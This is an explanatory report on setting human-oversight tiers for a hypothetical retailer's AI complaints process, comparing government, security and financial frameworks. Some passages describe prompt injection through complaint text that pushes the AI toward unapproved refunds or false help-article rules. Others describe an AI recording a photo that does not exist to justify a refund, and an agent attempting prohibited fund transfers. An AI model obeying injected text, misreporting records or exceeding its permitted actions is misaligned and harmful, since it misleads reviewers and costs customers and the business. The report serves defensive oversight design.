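# Assigning oversight tiers to AI processes that mix internal and customer-facing functions

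## Mixed AI processes and levels of human oversight

An AI process is a recurring piece of work, such as handling complaints or checking invoices, in which an AI system carries out some or all of the steps. It includes the model, the records the model reads, the tools it can operate and the people who receive the results. The Australian government bases its rules on AI in public agencies on a similar unit, the "use case", which *Appendix A* and its companion appendices define as "a specific application of an AI system or systems" serving some objective or task. One piece of software can therefore have several use cases, each with its own level of risk.

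A process is mixed when some of its steps stay inside the organisation and others reach customers or change what happens to them. Mixed processes often grow out of simpler ones. *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, by the consultants Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026), describes a company that runs a customer-service chatbot and then has the same system draft call summaries for its staff. The two uses share largely the same model and safeguards, although only the chatbot deals with customers.

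Any organisation that runs a mixed AI process has to decide how closely people watch it. An oversight tier is a set level of human checking that defines who checks the AI's work, whether they check before or after an action takes effect, how many cases they see, and what power they have to stop or reverse a mistake.

### The complaints example and the three tiers

The following example is invented. A retailer receives 1,000 complaints a day and gives them to an AI, which

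- (a) reads the ticket and the customer's order history;
- (b) writes a case note for the file;
- (c) drafts a reply;
- (d) sends the reply;
- (e) issues refunds of up to $100;
- (f) updates a help article that staff read and that the public chatbot uses for its answers.

Steps (a) to (c) look internal, since nothing has left the company when the draft is finished. Steps (d) and (e) reach the customer, and step (f) is both internal and customer-facing.

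This hypothetical retailer could run the process under any of three tiers. The table uses invented figures, in which 5% of cases raise a flag and the retailer samples 2%.

| Tier | Who checks, and when | Cases a person sees each day | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | A reviewer, before each consequential action takes effect | 1,000 | Nothing goes out until the reviewer approves it |
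| Exception review | A reviewer, but only when a case raises a flag or the AI is uncertain | 50 | Full power over those 50 cases, none over the other 950 |
| After-the-fact sampling | An auditor, once the AI has acted within fixed limits | 20 | The auditor can correct past cases and suspend the process |

If a check takes three minutes, pre-approval requires 50 hours of staff time a day, the work of a little over six full-time reviewers. Exception review requires two and a half hours, and sampling requires one. Most of the pressure to move down the table to lighter oversight comes from this difference in staff time.

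Exception review depends on flagging the right replies. The retailer can write rules that raise a flag, for instance when a customer mentions an injury, or it can have the AI report low confidence in its own answer. A wrong reply that triggers neither goes out unreviewed with the other 950. Sampling relies more heavily on the fixed limits, here the $100 cap, because the audit takes place after the money has been paid. A fault that paid the maximum on every complaint would cost $100,000 before the next morning's audit.

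### How published templates draw the line

Organisations that publish risk templates often begin with the audience. Japan's Digital Agency writes the rules on generative AI for the country's ministries. Its *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン*, revised in June 2026, tells ministries to move quickly on uses that seem low-risk, and gives internal administration as an example. To rate a project, officials consider whether an error could do serious harm in that line of work, who will use the system, and whether staff judge the output before anyone relies on it. The agency treats use by the general public as riskier than use by ministry officials.

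The AI Council Toolkit's *Risk Tiering*, an undated template from outside government, distinguishes internal-only uses from customer-facing ones in its tier descriptions. The lowest tier is "Internal use only, no external stakeholder impact", and the next covers uses that are "Customer-facing or employee-facing, but with human oversight". Mills and colleagues sort their examples in much the same way. They place an assistant that summarises internal meetings and drafts e-mails for the organiser to send in the lightest of their four lanes. An agent that uses a newly adopted model and outside data, and changes customers' account settings or starts transactions without approval, goes into the prohibited lane.

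Apart from its condition on audience, the toolkit's lowest tier requires that a use involve no personal data. The retailer's case note fails this requirement because it draws on an order history. The toolkit also has a worksheet of six yes-or-no questions, in which the user starts at Tier 1 and moves up one tier for each "yes". None of the questions is about whether customers see the output. Without a reviewer, the retailer's process gets one "yes" for possible financial harm and another for automated decisions, which puts it in Tier 3 with credit scoring. If the retailer has never used AI this way, a third "yes" moves the process to Tier 4, where it is either prohibited or referred to an executive for a decision. That seems like heavy oversight for refunds capped at $100.

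Two worked examples from the Digital Agency show more clearly that risk does not follow the internal or customer-facing label. In one, a ministry's staff run a tool that writes and sends replies to incoming e-mails without anyone checking them. The agency classes this as use by officials within a single ministry, its most internal category, but rates it high-risk because no official judges the output. In the outward-facing example, a site's registered users look for suitable public services with an AI search summary, which directs them to the right procedure page. The agency rates this low-risk because it considers that errors would not be serious and that these users can judge the results.

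The e-mail tool could have received a lower risk rating a year earlier. Under the first version of the rating logic, a ministry could use unchecked output and still get a low rating if the work was minor and the system stayed within that ministry. In January, the secretariat of the agency's advisory board argued for changing this in the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定方針案* (2026), a paper on how to revise the guideline. It wanted the ratings to cover image generation and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. It argued that any use of unchecked output from these systems should count as high-risk, because nobody could yet generalise about the effects, even in minor work.

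Authorities also define "internal" differently. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) surveyed the banks it supervises on their use of AI. In its summary, the HKMA (2024) classed "drafting customer responses" as customer-facing, but not summarising, translation, coding or internal chatbots. Japan's category depends on who operates the tool, while Hong Kong's depends on who the text is meant for, so the draft reply in step (c) of the retailer's process would be internal in Japan and customer-facing in Hong Kong.

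The Japanese rating takes human checking as an input, so a project can score low partly because officials judge each output. If the ministry later removes that check, the low rating no longer holds, so it can't be used to justify the removal. Most of the templates also govern project review before launch. A high rating in Japan sends the project to the advisory board, and the toolkit's Tier 3 calls for a full council review with an impact assessment, but neither step determines how many live cases a person will check afterwards. AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement Risk-Based AI Governance Processes* comes closer to connecting project review with checks on live cases, because it advises linking each risk level to requirements such as documentation, human review or executive approval.

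### Where internal and customer-facing work overlap

Even with an agreed definition, the retailer would struggle to sort its six steps into two piles. There are four sources of difficulty.

Internal text can reach customers later. Customers don't see the case note from step (b), but the AI reads it again when it drafts the reply, as does any employee who picks up the complaint. If the note wrongly records that a parcel arrived, the refusal that follows will be wrong too. In step (f), an edit meant for staff directly becomes the chatbot's answer to the public. The Digital Agency sorted its January examples of AI failures by the stage at which they arise, and some follow this path. In one, inaccurate speech input changes the meaning of an important record. In another, staff put an odd-looking generated image into a public document, and criticism comes only after publication.

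Internal scores can shape decisions about customers who never see them. In step (a), the AI might rate each complaint for urgency, or each customer for likely refund abuse, and store the rating where only staff can see it. The rating still influences who waits and who gets money back. Under one criterion, the Australian Government's policy applies wherever AI will "materially influence administrative decisions" that affect individuals, regardless of who reads the output. A separate criterion covers cases where, without human review, the public might interact directly with the AI or its outputs, or be significantly affected by them. A retailer's refund is not an administrative decision, but the first criterion would suit it reasonably well if the word "administrative" were removed.

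Reading a ticket seems the safest of the six steps, but it brings a stranger's text into internal systems. A customer can include a line saying that a manager has already approved the refund and that the AI should pay it at once. This is prompt injection, text that a model may follow as though its operator had written it. If step (e) is connected, the line might trigger a payment. The Digital Agency planned to have ministries forbid prompt injection in the terms of use for public-facing systems, which gives them grounds to act against a culprit but will not deter a determined one. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI* that the finished guideline also lists technical countermeasures and advises ministries to layer as many as they can, because any single one may fail.

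A template that treats internal uses as harmless would miss their effects on employees. Suppose the retailer's managers use the case notes to count how many complaints each packer caused, and use the counts in annual appraisals. No customer sees the counts, but they affect the packers' pay. The AI Council Toolkit places employee-facing uses in the same tier as customer-facing ones, gives advisory performance analytics as an example, and puts hiring screening one tier higher. The Australian Government lists recruitment and other employment decisions among the areas that agencies should consider carefully, but adds that such uses are not automatically high-risk.

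### The starting tier and later changes

The retailer has two decisions to make, months apart and based on different evidence. On the first day, it knows what the process can do and whom it can affect, but it has no results. It could give the whole process the tier that its most exposed step needs, set a separate tier for each action, or set tiers by materiality, meaning how much a failure would matter to customers, the company or others. The Australian Government gives agencies a similar choice for general-purpose tools such as Microsoft Copilot. Agencies may treat the tool as one complex use case and act on its highest risk, or assess each use separately.

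After three months, the retailer will have handled about 90,000 complaints and can consider promotion (a move to a tier with less oversight) or demotion (a move back to one with more). The evidence for this decision is now a track record, meaning the documented results of a given configuration on a given kind of work over a stated period. A description of the process cannot provide this. Even with a good record, step (e) still pays out money, which may have been why the retailer chose pre-approval.

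Templates tend to treat these decisions as one. One of the toolkit's six questions is whether the use of AI is new to the organisation. A retailer that filled in the worksheet again after a year could answer "no" and drop a tier, regardless of how well the AI had performed. Mills and colleagues expect fewer projects to need their deepest review as companies build up "proven guardrails", but they give no way to measure whether a guardrail is proven.

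The HKMA ties oversight to time more openly. In its circular *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it asks banks to keep a human in control of decisions "during the early stage" of customer-facing use, so that the model's outputs are accurate and do not mislead. During this stage banks should also, as far as practicable, let customers opt out of generative AI or request human intervention. For the retailer, this would mean something close to pre-approval at first, with lighter oversight possible later. The circular does not define when the early stage ends, so each bank has to decide whether to go by months elapsed, cases handled without error or a measured error rate.

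## Setting one tier by the most exposed function

The simplest way for the retailer to choose a starting tier is to give the whole process the tier that its most exposed step needs. The most exposed step is the one where an error would reach a customer most directly, with the least chance for anyone to stop it. The retailer lists everything the process can do, finds that step, and works out which tier it would need if it ran alone. If people can't agree on whether a step reaches customers, or on which of two tiers fits, they choose the higher tier.

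The rule favours the higher tier in cases of doubt because the two possible mistakes affect different people. If the tier is too heavy, the retailer has higher wage costs and slower replies, and will probably notice within a month. If it is too light, customers bear the consequences first, and the retailer may hear from only some of them. The rule also makes some disputes about definitions irrelevant. The drafted reply in step (c) counts as internal in Japan and customer-facing in Hong Kong, but the retailer need not decide which classification is right, because sending the reply and paying the refund already put the process in the top tier.

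### The high-water mark in US security standards

The best-developed precedent comes from computer security. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199, is a mandatory standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that covers all federal systems except national security systems. Agencies use it to rate the harm that would follow if a given type of information lost its confidentiality (someone sees it without permission), integrity (someone wrongly alters or destroys it) or availability (people can't get to it when they need it). The rating is low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one.

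NIST's *Tips and Techniques for Systems* lists four steps. The agency identifies the types of information in the system, gives each type provisional levels, reviews and adjusts those levels, and then assigns a category to the system. The high-water mark comes in at the last step. For each of the three objectives, the system takes the highest level that any of its information has. One of NIST's examples is a system that a contracting office uses for large purchases:

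| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive contract information | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| The system as a whole | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

FIPS 199 gives the system three separate levels. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200, 2006) reduces them to one by taking the highest. The purchasing system is therefore a moderate-impact system, and its routine paperwork gets moderate protection too. NIST uses the highest level because the three objectives depend on each other, so a compromise of one usually affects the others. The overall level determines which of three predefined sets of security measures, called baselines, the agency has to start from.

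Agencies can then tailor the baseline to the particular system. FIPS 199 has no rules on tailoring, but FIPS 200 allows exceptions to individual measures if the appropriate officials approve them and the agency documents the resulting set in the system's security plan. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) gives the detailed rules. An agency may drop a measure only for a risk-based reason, which it must record, and may not drop one that the law requires.

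Tailoring can partly undo the high-water mark. If a measure protects only one objective, and that objective had a lower level before the overall rating raised it, the agency may use the lower baseline's version of the measure, provided that a risk assessment supports the change and security-relevant information stays as well protected. The purchasing system is rated low for availability, so the office could perhaps leave out a contingency-planning measure that appears in the moderate baseline but not in the low one. An agency can also replace a measure that is impractical or too expensive with a comparable one. For example, a small office without enough people to separate duties might audit its work more often instead.

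The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which covers US intelligence, weapons and military command systems, among others, follows a different rule. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) keeps the three levels separate instead of combining them into one, so that security measures fit each system more closely and need less tailoring afterwards. CNSS still uses the high-water mark within each objective. This supports taking the highest level across different kinds of information, but not letting a need for secrecy raise the requirements for availability.

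The analogy with human oversight also has a weakness, because overprotecting harmless work takes much more effort when a person must approve it. Once an agency has encrypted a database, protecting one more harmless record takes almost no extra effort, whereas each human approval takes the retailer three minutes.

### Liability for what the system tells customers

Customers can't see which part of a company produced a statement they rely on, and the company may find it hard to disown that statement. Lawyers discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, as an example.

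Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought one-way tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle the matter.

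Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, and it relied on contract terms that it never submitted as evidence.

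Rivers rejected all of this. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer and lost money. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

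The decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In a message to a law mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. A post on Barry Sookman's blog, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools, which suggests the outcome was not eccentric.

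The same reasoning could apply to the retailer's internal steps. If the reply repeats a mistake from the case note, the retailer has made a false statement to the customer, and explaining that the error began in an internal file would probably not help. That is a good reason to check the notes as carefully as the replies. However, the legal standard in *Moffatt* was reasonable care, which may not require a person to approve every message. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no safeguards to assess and did not say how much checking would have been enough.

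### Customer text inside the process

In the retailer's process, the same model handles every step and can use the same tools throughout. The steps also share a context, the text available to the model at a given moment, which includes both the customer's words and the retailer's instructions. A prompt injection in a complaint can therefore take effect at a step that no customer sees.

Suppose the reply is polite and correct, but the AI also copies a false refund rule from the complaint into the help article. The public chatbot then repeats the rule to other customers. A reviewer who approved only replies and refunds would miss the change to the article. Even a customer who honestly confuses two orders can cause the AI to put the wrong one in the case note, and the next employee to open the file may take it as the retailer's own finding.

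NIST's reason for its single overall level is similar. In another of its examples, in FIPS 199, a power plant's control system holds sensor readings, which need no confidentiality, and administrative records, which need little. The high-water mark sets the system's confidentiality level at low, but the plant's managers raise it to moderate because a breach could also expose how the system works. The shared system is more sensitive than any of the information it handles, and the same may be true of a model that can read every complaint and pay refunds.

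Both standards deal with security breaches in ordinary computer systems, so they support the argument only by analogy. The argument also depends on the steps sharing a context and tools, so it would be weaker if the retailer split the process into separate parts.

### Auditing one tier

A single tier gives an auditor less to examine. The auditor takes a sample of replies, refunds and article changes, and checks that a person approved each one before it took effect. If every step had its own tier, the auditor would also have to check whether each step was in the right tier and still matched its description. NIST's FIPS 199 also gives up some precision for simplicity. It acknowledges that the programs in a system could have their own security categories, but leaves them out on the assumption that the ratings for the information already cover the worst case.

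The rule also leaves teams with less to gain from favourable labels. A manager might persuade colleagues that case notes and drafts are internal and that help articles are mainly for staff, but the tier stays the same as long as the process still sends replies. CNSS similarly forbids changing a system's category to reflect a management decision to have stricter or looser measures. Managers who want fewer measures have to justify each removal through tailoring, and CNSS does not accept a shortage of resources as a justification.

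### Queues, tired reviewers and relabelled processes

The main drawback of the rule is that harmless steps have to wait. If a complaint arrives at 6 p.m., after the reviewers have gone home, and its case note needs approval like everything else, there will be no note until morning, and an employee who takes a call from the customer at 8 p.m. will find an empty file. The company that Mills and colleagues describe would have a similar problem if it treated its chatbot and its call summaries as one process, because staff would have to wait for approval of summaries of calls they had just finished.

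Supporters of the rule can answer this with exemptions modelled on NIST's tailoring. The whole process starts in the highest tier that any step needs. A team that wants to exempt a step has to justify it in writing, recording what the step does, why an error there would do little harm or be caught in time, and who agreed to the exemption.

In practice, organisations may not do this work. *Step 2 Specify Controls*, a guide from HITRUST, criticises NIST's tailoring process for being "neither prescriptive nor managed" and claims that, more often than not, organisations don't tailor at all. HITRUST promotes its own security framework, so it has an interest in finding fault with NIST's process, but the problem is plausible. If nobody at the retailer applies for exemptions, harmless steps will stay in the queue indefinitely. If managers grant every request, the retailer will end up with a separate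 tier for each step and more paperwork.

Reviewers also get tired. About six people would each have to approve around 160 cases a day, and if nearly all the cases are sound, some reviewers may start to click "approve" without reading. Exemptions help a little by reducing what they have to read. But the retailer would have 1,000 replies to approve under any arrangement that requires pre-approval for replies, so fatigue is more an objection to pre-approval than to using a single tier.

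A single tier makes it harder for teams to gain from relabelling steps within a process, but it also gives them more reason to define the process so that it leaves out customer-facing steps, since one such step raises the tier of everything else. The retailer's automation team could claim that its process ends with the draft in step (c) and that a separate mailing system sends the reply. The process would then appear to be internal, even though the work would be the same.

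The retailer can reduce this risk by having someone outside the team draw the boundary. Under CNSS's rules, the owner of each type of information sets its impact level, even if another organisation runs the system, and a separate official approves the system's category. The retailer could give the decision to its head of customer relations, who would trace the AI's output to its final use, whichever software sends it. This only works if that person understands what the software does.

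### The complaints process under this rule

The retailer's most exposed steps are (d), which sends customers a statement the retailer may be held responsible for, and (e), which pays out money. Both need pre-approval because, on the first day, the retailer has no results showing that the AI does either well. It is less clear whether edits to the help article in step (f) also need pre-approval, but under the rule, doubtful cases get the stricter tier. The whole process therefore starts in pre-approval.

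This requires 1,000 approvals a day, assuming that a reviewer approves the case note, the reply, any refund and any change to the help article together for each complaint. If the retailer required a separate approval for each action, it could need up to 4,000 on a day when every complaint led to a refund and an article change.

Two exemptions would be fairly easy to justify. The AI could read tickets and draft replies without waiting, because a reviewer will see the draft before it goes out. It could also save each case note immediately, marked as unreviewed. The retailer would document the reason, which is that staff need the note if the customer calls and can see from the mark that they should check it first. As a condition of this second exemption, the retailer should bar the AI from using an unreviewed note when it handles another complaint. Both exemptions would shorten the wait for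 staff, but the retailer would still need 1,000 approvals a day, because every complaint ends in a reply that a person has to approve.

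## Setting a separate tier for each action

The retailer could give each action its own tier, which would avoid the queue for case notes without the need to write exemptions. It would list the actions the AI can take, work out how much harm a mistake in each could cause and whether anyone could undo it, and set the checks to match. Saving a note and paying a refund would then have different tiers, even though the same model does both within a few seconds.

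The main argument for setting a separate tier for each action is that it lets reviewers spend more time on the actions that need checking. A reviewer who has three minutes to approve a note, a reply, a refund and an article change has an average of 45 seconds for each. If the note no longer needs approval, some of that time can go to checking whether the refund is due. According to *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, uniform oversight either slows routine work badly or lets a consequential decision through unchecked. AWS recommends letting the AI take low-risk, reversible actions alone, keeping an operator aware of medium-risk ones, and requiring approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. AWS sells the software it suggests for enforcing these tiers, but the argument doesn't depend on using that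 software.

Actions are also easier to identify than audiences. People at the retailer may disagree about whether a help article is internal, but they can check whether the AI's login lets it publish one. If refunds go wrong, the retailer can suspend only refunds, and staff will still get their case notes.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

The most detailed vocabulary for separating actions comes from financial services. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document, the Profile, for each AI agent that a bank or insurer puts to work. Several of them are at MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and Hsu formerly headed a US banking regulator. A Profile covers the agent as the company has set it up, with its model, tools, login permissions and settings, and describes it on four axes:

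- the autonomy tier, which is how much the agent does without a person and who takes over when it can't continue;
- the operational design domain, which is the setting it is meant for, including the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure;
- the action classes, which are the kinds of action it may take and the kinds it may not;
- the control envelope, which is the set of safeguards around it, such as approval gates, spending caps and logs.

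The company then claims that the agent works reliably at that tier, in that domain, for those actions and under those controls. A tester can disprove the claim, for instance by finding that the agent's login permits an action on the prohibited list.

There are five autonomy tiers. The last column of the table applies them to the retailer.

| Tier | What the AI does | Who takes over | At the retailer |
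|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, but takes no action | Nobody needs to, because a person is doing the task | The AI suggests points to cover, and an employee writes the reply |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person | An employee asks for a draft, edits it and sends it |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person | The AI prepares the case, and a reviewer approves the reply and refund |
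| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a defined hazard | A person, after the AI hands over the case | A reviewer sees only flagged complaints |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time, while software blocks everything else | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | The AI pays refunds within its limits, and payments stop if the order database fails |

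T2 is close to pre-approval, T3 to exception review and T4 to after-the-fact sampling. A company can claim T2 only if its approval logs show that reviewers really consider what they approve. An agent gets the status U, for unprofiled, if nobody has specified its limits or its fallback. Hsu and colleagues treat this status as a problem to fix.

The Profile assigns an autonomy tier to the whole deployment, so it doesn't tier purely by action. It separates actions along its third axis, which has twelve classes.

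| Class | Kind of action | How far someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Not applicable |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Fully |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Fully |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Reversible |
| A6 | Commit internally, such as closing a case | Partly |
| A7 | Communicate outside the organisation | Hard to reverse |
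| A8 | Make a bounded transaction, such as blocking a card | Partly |
| A9 | Move funds | Irreversible |
| A10 | File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change access rights or infrastructure | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
| A12 | Create or delegate to other agents | Amplifies what the agent can do |

The order reflects consequences as well as reversibility, so a bounded transaction ranks above an external message, even though the message may be harder to take back.

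Most of the retailer's problem involves classes A5, A7 and A9. An employee can correct a wrong case note (A5), and there is no harm if nobody has relied on it before then. The retailer can correct a wrong reply (A7) with a second message, but the customer may already have acted on the first, as Moffatt did when he bought his tickets. The retailer can't recover a mistaken refund (A9) unless the customer agrees to return it, and pursuing $100 could easily cost more than $100. An action's class can also depend on how the retailer sets it up. If the retailer held every refund for 24 hours so that staff could cancel it, the refund would be closer to A8.

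Hsu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bank's agent that handles payments that have failed or need repair. The bank does not let the agent move funds autonomously and requires human approval for any message to a customer. The agent's Profile therefore permits reading, analysing, drafting and internal writing, and prohibits moving funds and messaging customers. When the agent attempts to move funds anyway, software blocks and logs the attempt.

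The Profile is a proposal that its authors circulated for comment in September 2026, and nobody has shown that using it reduces harm. Its first planned milestone is modest: two institutions describing the same deployment in the same words. Its research questions still include which of its measures best predict real incidents. The Profile also leaves the choice of safeguards to each institution and its regulators, so the retailer could classify all six steps correctly and still have to decide how closely to check each one.

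### A trigger rule based on customer proximity

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, goes further and provides a rule that assigns tiers. It applies to AI agents that write software for banks and other regulated firms. One of its inputs is CP, which stands for customer proximity. CP is direct if the code affects a customer-facing system, indirect if it supports one, and internal if it does neither. The other inputs are regulatory impact, reversibility and the sensitivity of the data. Kang numbers the tiers from the strictest down:

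1. Tier 1 covers code for functions that a regulator treats as strategic, such as credit approval. A person approves the plan before the AI writes anything, and later approves the release.
2. Tier 2 covers code whose CP is direct. It also covers code whose CP is indirect, if the task involves personal data or the change is irreversible. The AI writes and tests the code alone, but a person approves the release.
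3. Tier 3 covers the rest. The AI writes, tests and releases the code, and people step in when monitoring shows a problem.

A task must pass two more checks before it goes to Tier 3. If the system has low confidence in its own classification, the task goes to Tier 1. If the code connects to a strategic function, the task goes to Tier 1 when the connection is direct and to Tier 2 when it is indirect.

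The indirect category is the most useful part for a mixed process. The retailer's case note is not customer-facing, but it supports the reply and contains personal data, so by analogy with Kang's rule it would go in Tier 2.

However, the order of the checks can give a riskier task less oversight. Kang's published procedure puts every non-strategic task with direct CP in Tier 2 before checking confidence. An uncertain change to a customer's payment screen therefore gets Tier 2, while an equally uncertain change to an internal tool gets the stricter Tier 1. This contradicts Kang's claims that raising any risk never reduces oversight and that uncertain cases move to a stricter tier. A company could correct this by running the confidence and dependency checks first. The procedure also allows an irreversible internal task involving personal data into Tier 3, although Kang's description of that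 tier requires low risk on every dimension.

Kang has no data from companies using the rule. Kang instead compares it with other frameworks and with the Bank of Thailand's policy on AI risk, and estimates how much of the AI's coding speed would remain after the checks. The central estimate is 91%, with a range of 84% to 97%. It assumes that 70% of tasks fall in Tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed, 20% fall in Tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% fall in Tier 1 and keep 55%. The estimate depends entirely on those assumptions, and it covers speed, not errors. The rule also classifies changes to code, which a bank can test before release and often roll back afterwards, whereas it can't take back a reply once a customer has received it.

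### Checking an action just before it executes

A fixed list treats all actions of one kind alike. A customer's first refund, for $20, and tenth refund, for $95, are both A9, although most managers would want to see the second. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), banks, and financial technology firms published a white paper that deals with such differences. Its framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), puts a check between an agent's decision to act and the action itself.

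*MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, lists four components. The first confirms that the agent is the registered one. The second is a repository of rules, which can come from company policy, regulation, product terms or the customer's own instructions. The third, the disposition engine, compares the proposed action with those rules and assigns one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. Fintech News Singapore explains that "observe" means letting the action proceed while flagging it for monitoring. The fourth is a tamper-evident log of every decision.

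At the retailer, the system might automatically issue a $20 refund for a parcel that the carrier lists as lost, refer a customer's tenth refund to a person, and deny a $140 refund because it exceeds the cap. The amount of human checking would then depend on the details of each refund as well as on the type of action.

A company can have the agent produce a record of each action it proposes, or it can install a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway looks safer for the retailer because it doesn't rely on the agent to submit its own actions for checking. Either way, software can only check actions against written rules. An $80 refund to a real customer could pass every check even if the parcel arrived safely and the agent wrongly recorded it as lost.

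Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not set out what supervisors expect. Charltons Quantum, another law firm, expects that to change. Its *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* advises firms in Singapore to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because earlier MAS frameworks also began as voluntary guidance. The use cases in the SAFR white paper, from Mastercard, Visa, Manulife and others, suggest that firms can fit these checks into real systems, but they do not show that the checks catch more errors than a human approver would.

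### Harmless steps that combine

Tiering by action assumes that people can judge each action on its own. That assumption fails when several routine actions add up to a serious one. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* gives the example of a finance agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. Such an agent could pay a supplier that doesn't exist. Companies have long divided these tasks among employees so that no one can complete a payment alone.

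The retailer has a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose the AI writes in a case note that the customer sent a photo of a broken lamp, although the ticket has no photo. It then proposes a $70 refund and cites the note. The reviewer sees what looks like a documented claim and approves the refund. Refunds had the strictest tier, but the mistake came from the case note, which had a lighter one.

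One remedy, based on Kang's dependency check, is to raise the tier of any step that feeds directly into a consequential one. Taken literally, this would put almost everything the retailer's AI does into pre-approval, since reading, noting and drafting all feed into the reply, and the retailer would be back to a single tier. It can keep separate tiers only where it breaks the connection between steps. In the lamp example, the approval screen could show the original ticket and its attachments instead of the AI's note, so that a false note could no longer justify a refund.

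The approval also has to cover the exact payment that goes out. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to an exact amount, recipient and account, so the agent can't alter the transaction afterwards. If a reviewer approves $70 to the card used for the lamp, the payment system should reject a payment of $90 or a payment to another card.

Testing each step separately will not reveal these combinations. Hsu and colleagues make the same point about systems in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. No single agent can do all three, so testers have to examine the system as a whole. The retailer could run a copy of its process with payments disconnected and feed it difficult complaints, such as ones that claim a manager's approval, confuse two orders or refer to a missing photo. Testers would follow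 each complaint through to the reply, the refund and the help article, though a good result would cover only the combinations that someone thought to try.

### Small refunds that add up

The retailer's $100 cap limits each refund but not the total. A customer with ten orders could complain about all of them and receive up to $1,000. If the AI can't pay a $400 claim in one refund, it might pay it in four. Pre-approval may not catch this either, because the ten complaints could go to several of the six reviewers on duty, each of whom sees one or two reasonable refunds.

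The retailer could address this problem with cumulative caps, such as one refund per order, a monthly limit for each customer, and a daily limit for the whole process. If it normally refunds about $8,000 a day, it might stop all refunds at $12,000 until a manager has reviewed the pattern. That would limit the loss from a fault to $12,000 before review, compared with a possible $100,000 if only single refunds were capped. The payment system has to keep the count, since the AI may not have a record of earlier refunds.

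The limits need to suit the way an AI works. KPMG warns that automation can break activity into thousands of small steps at all hours, which strains thresholds that companies designed around human behaviour. An alarm that goes off when an employee issues 30 refunds an hour would be of little use here, since the AI might issue that many on a normal day. The retailer would do better to base its alarms on the AI's usual volume and on totals for each customer and product.

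Caps work better against sudden failures than slow ones. If the AI wrongly pays out an extra $500 a day, the daily total stays well below the $12,000 cap, and the retailer loses $45,000 in 90 days. Only checks on individual cases would find the error. A cap can also stop legitimate refunds after a product recall, so someone has to be available to raise it. AWS advises companies to set a time limit on each approval request, after which the system passes it to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default.

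### Read-only access that exposes data

Reading is the lowest of the twelve action classes. Hsu and colleagues consider even a fully autonomous agent that only reads to be less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click. They add that access to sensitive data can considerably raise the risk of a read-only system, and they record that sensitivity separately. The Profile does not cover leaks and thefts through security flaws.

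The retailer can't leave them out, because its order histories contain home addresses, and some include purchases customers would prefer to keep private. If two customers have the same name and the AI opens the wrong file, it might put one person's address into a reply to the other. The reviewer could easily approve that reply, since the address looks like ordinary order information. Once the reply has gone out, correcting the record doesn't undo the disclosure.

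It is better to prevent the AI from opening the wrong file. When a complaint arrives, the system can give the AI access only to the orders of the account that filed it, and can remove details the reply doesn't need, such as full card numbers. The control catalogue in Hsu and colleagues' draft includes both measures. The retailer can reasonably leave reading in the lightest tier if it uses them, but it lacks that justification if the AI can search every customer's history.

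### Limits in a prompt and limits in software

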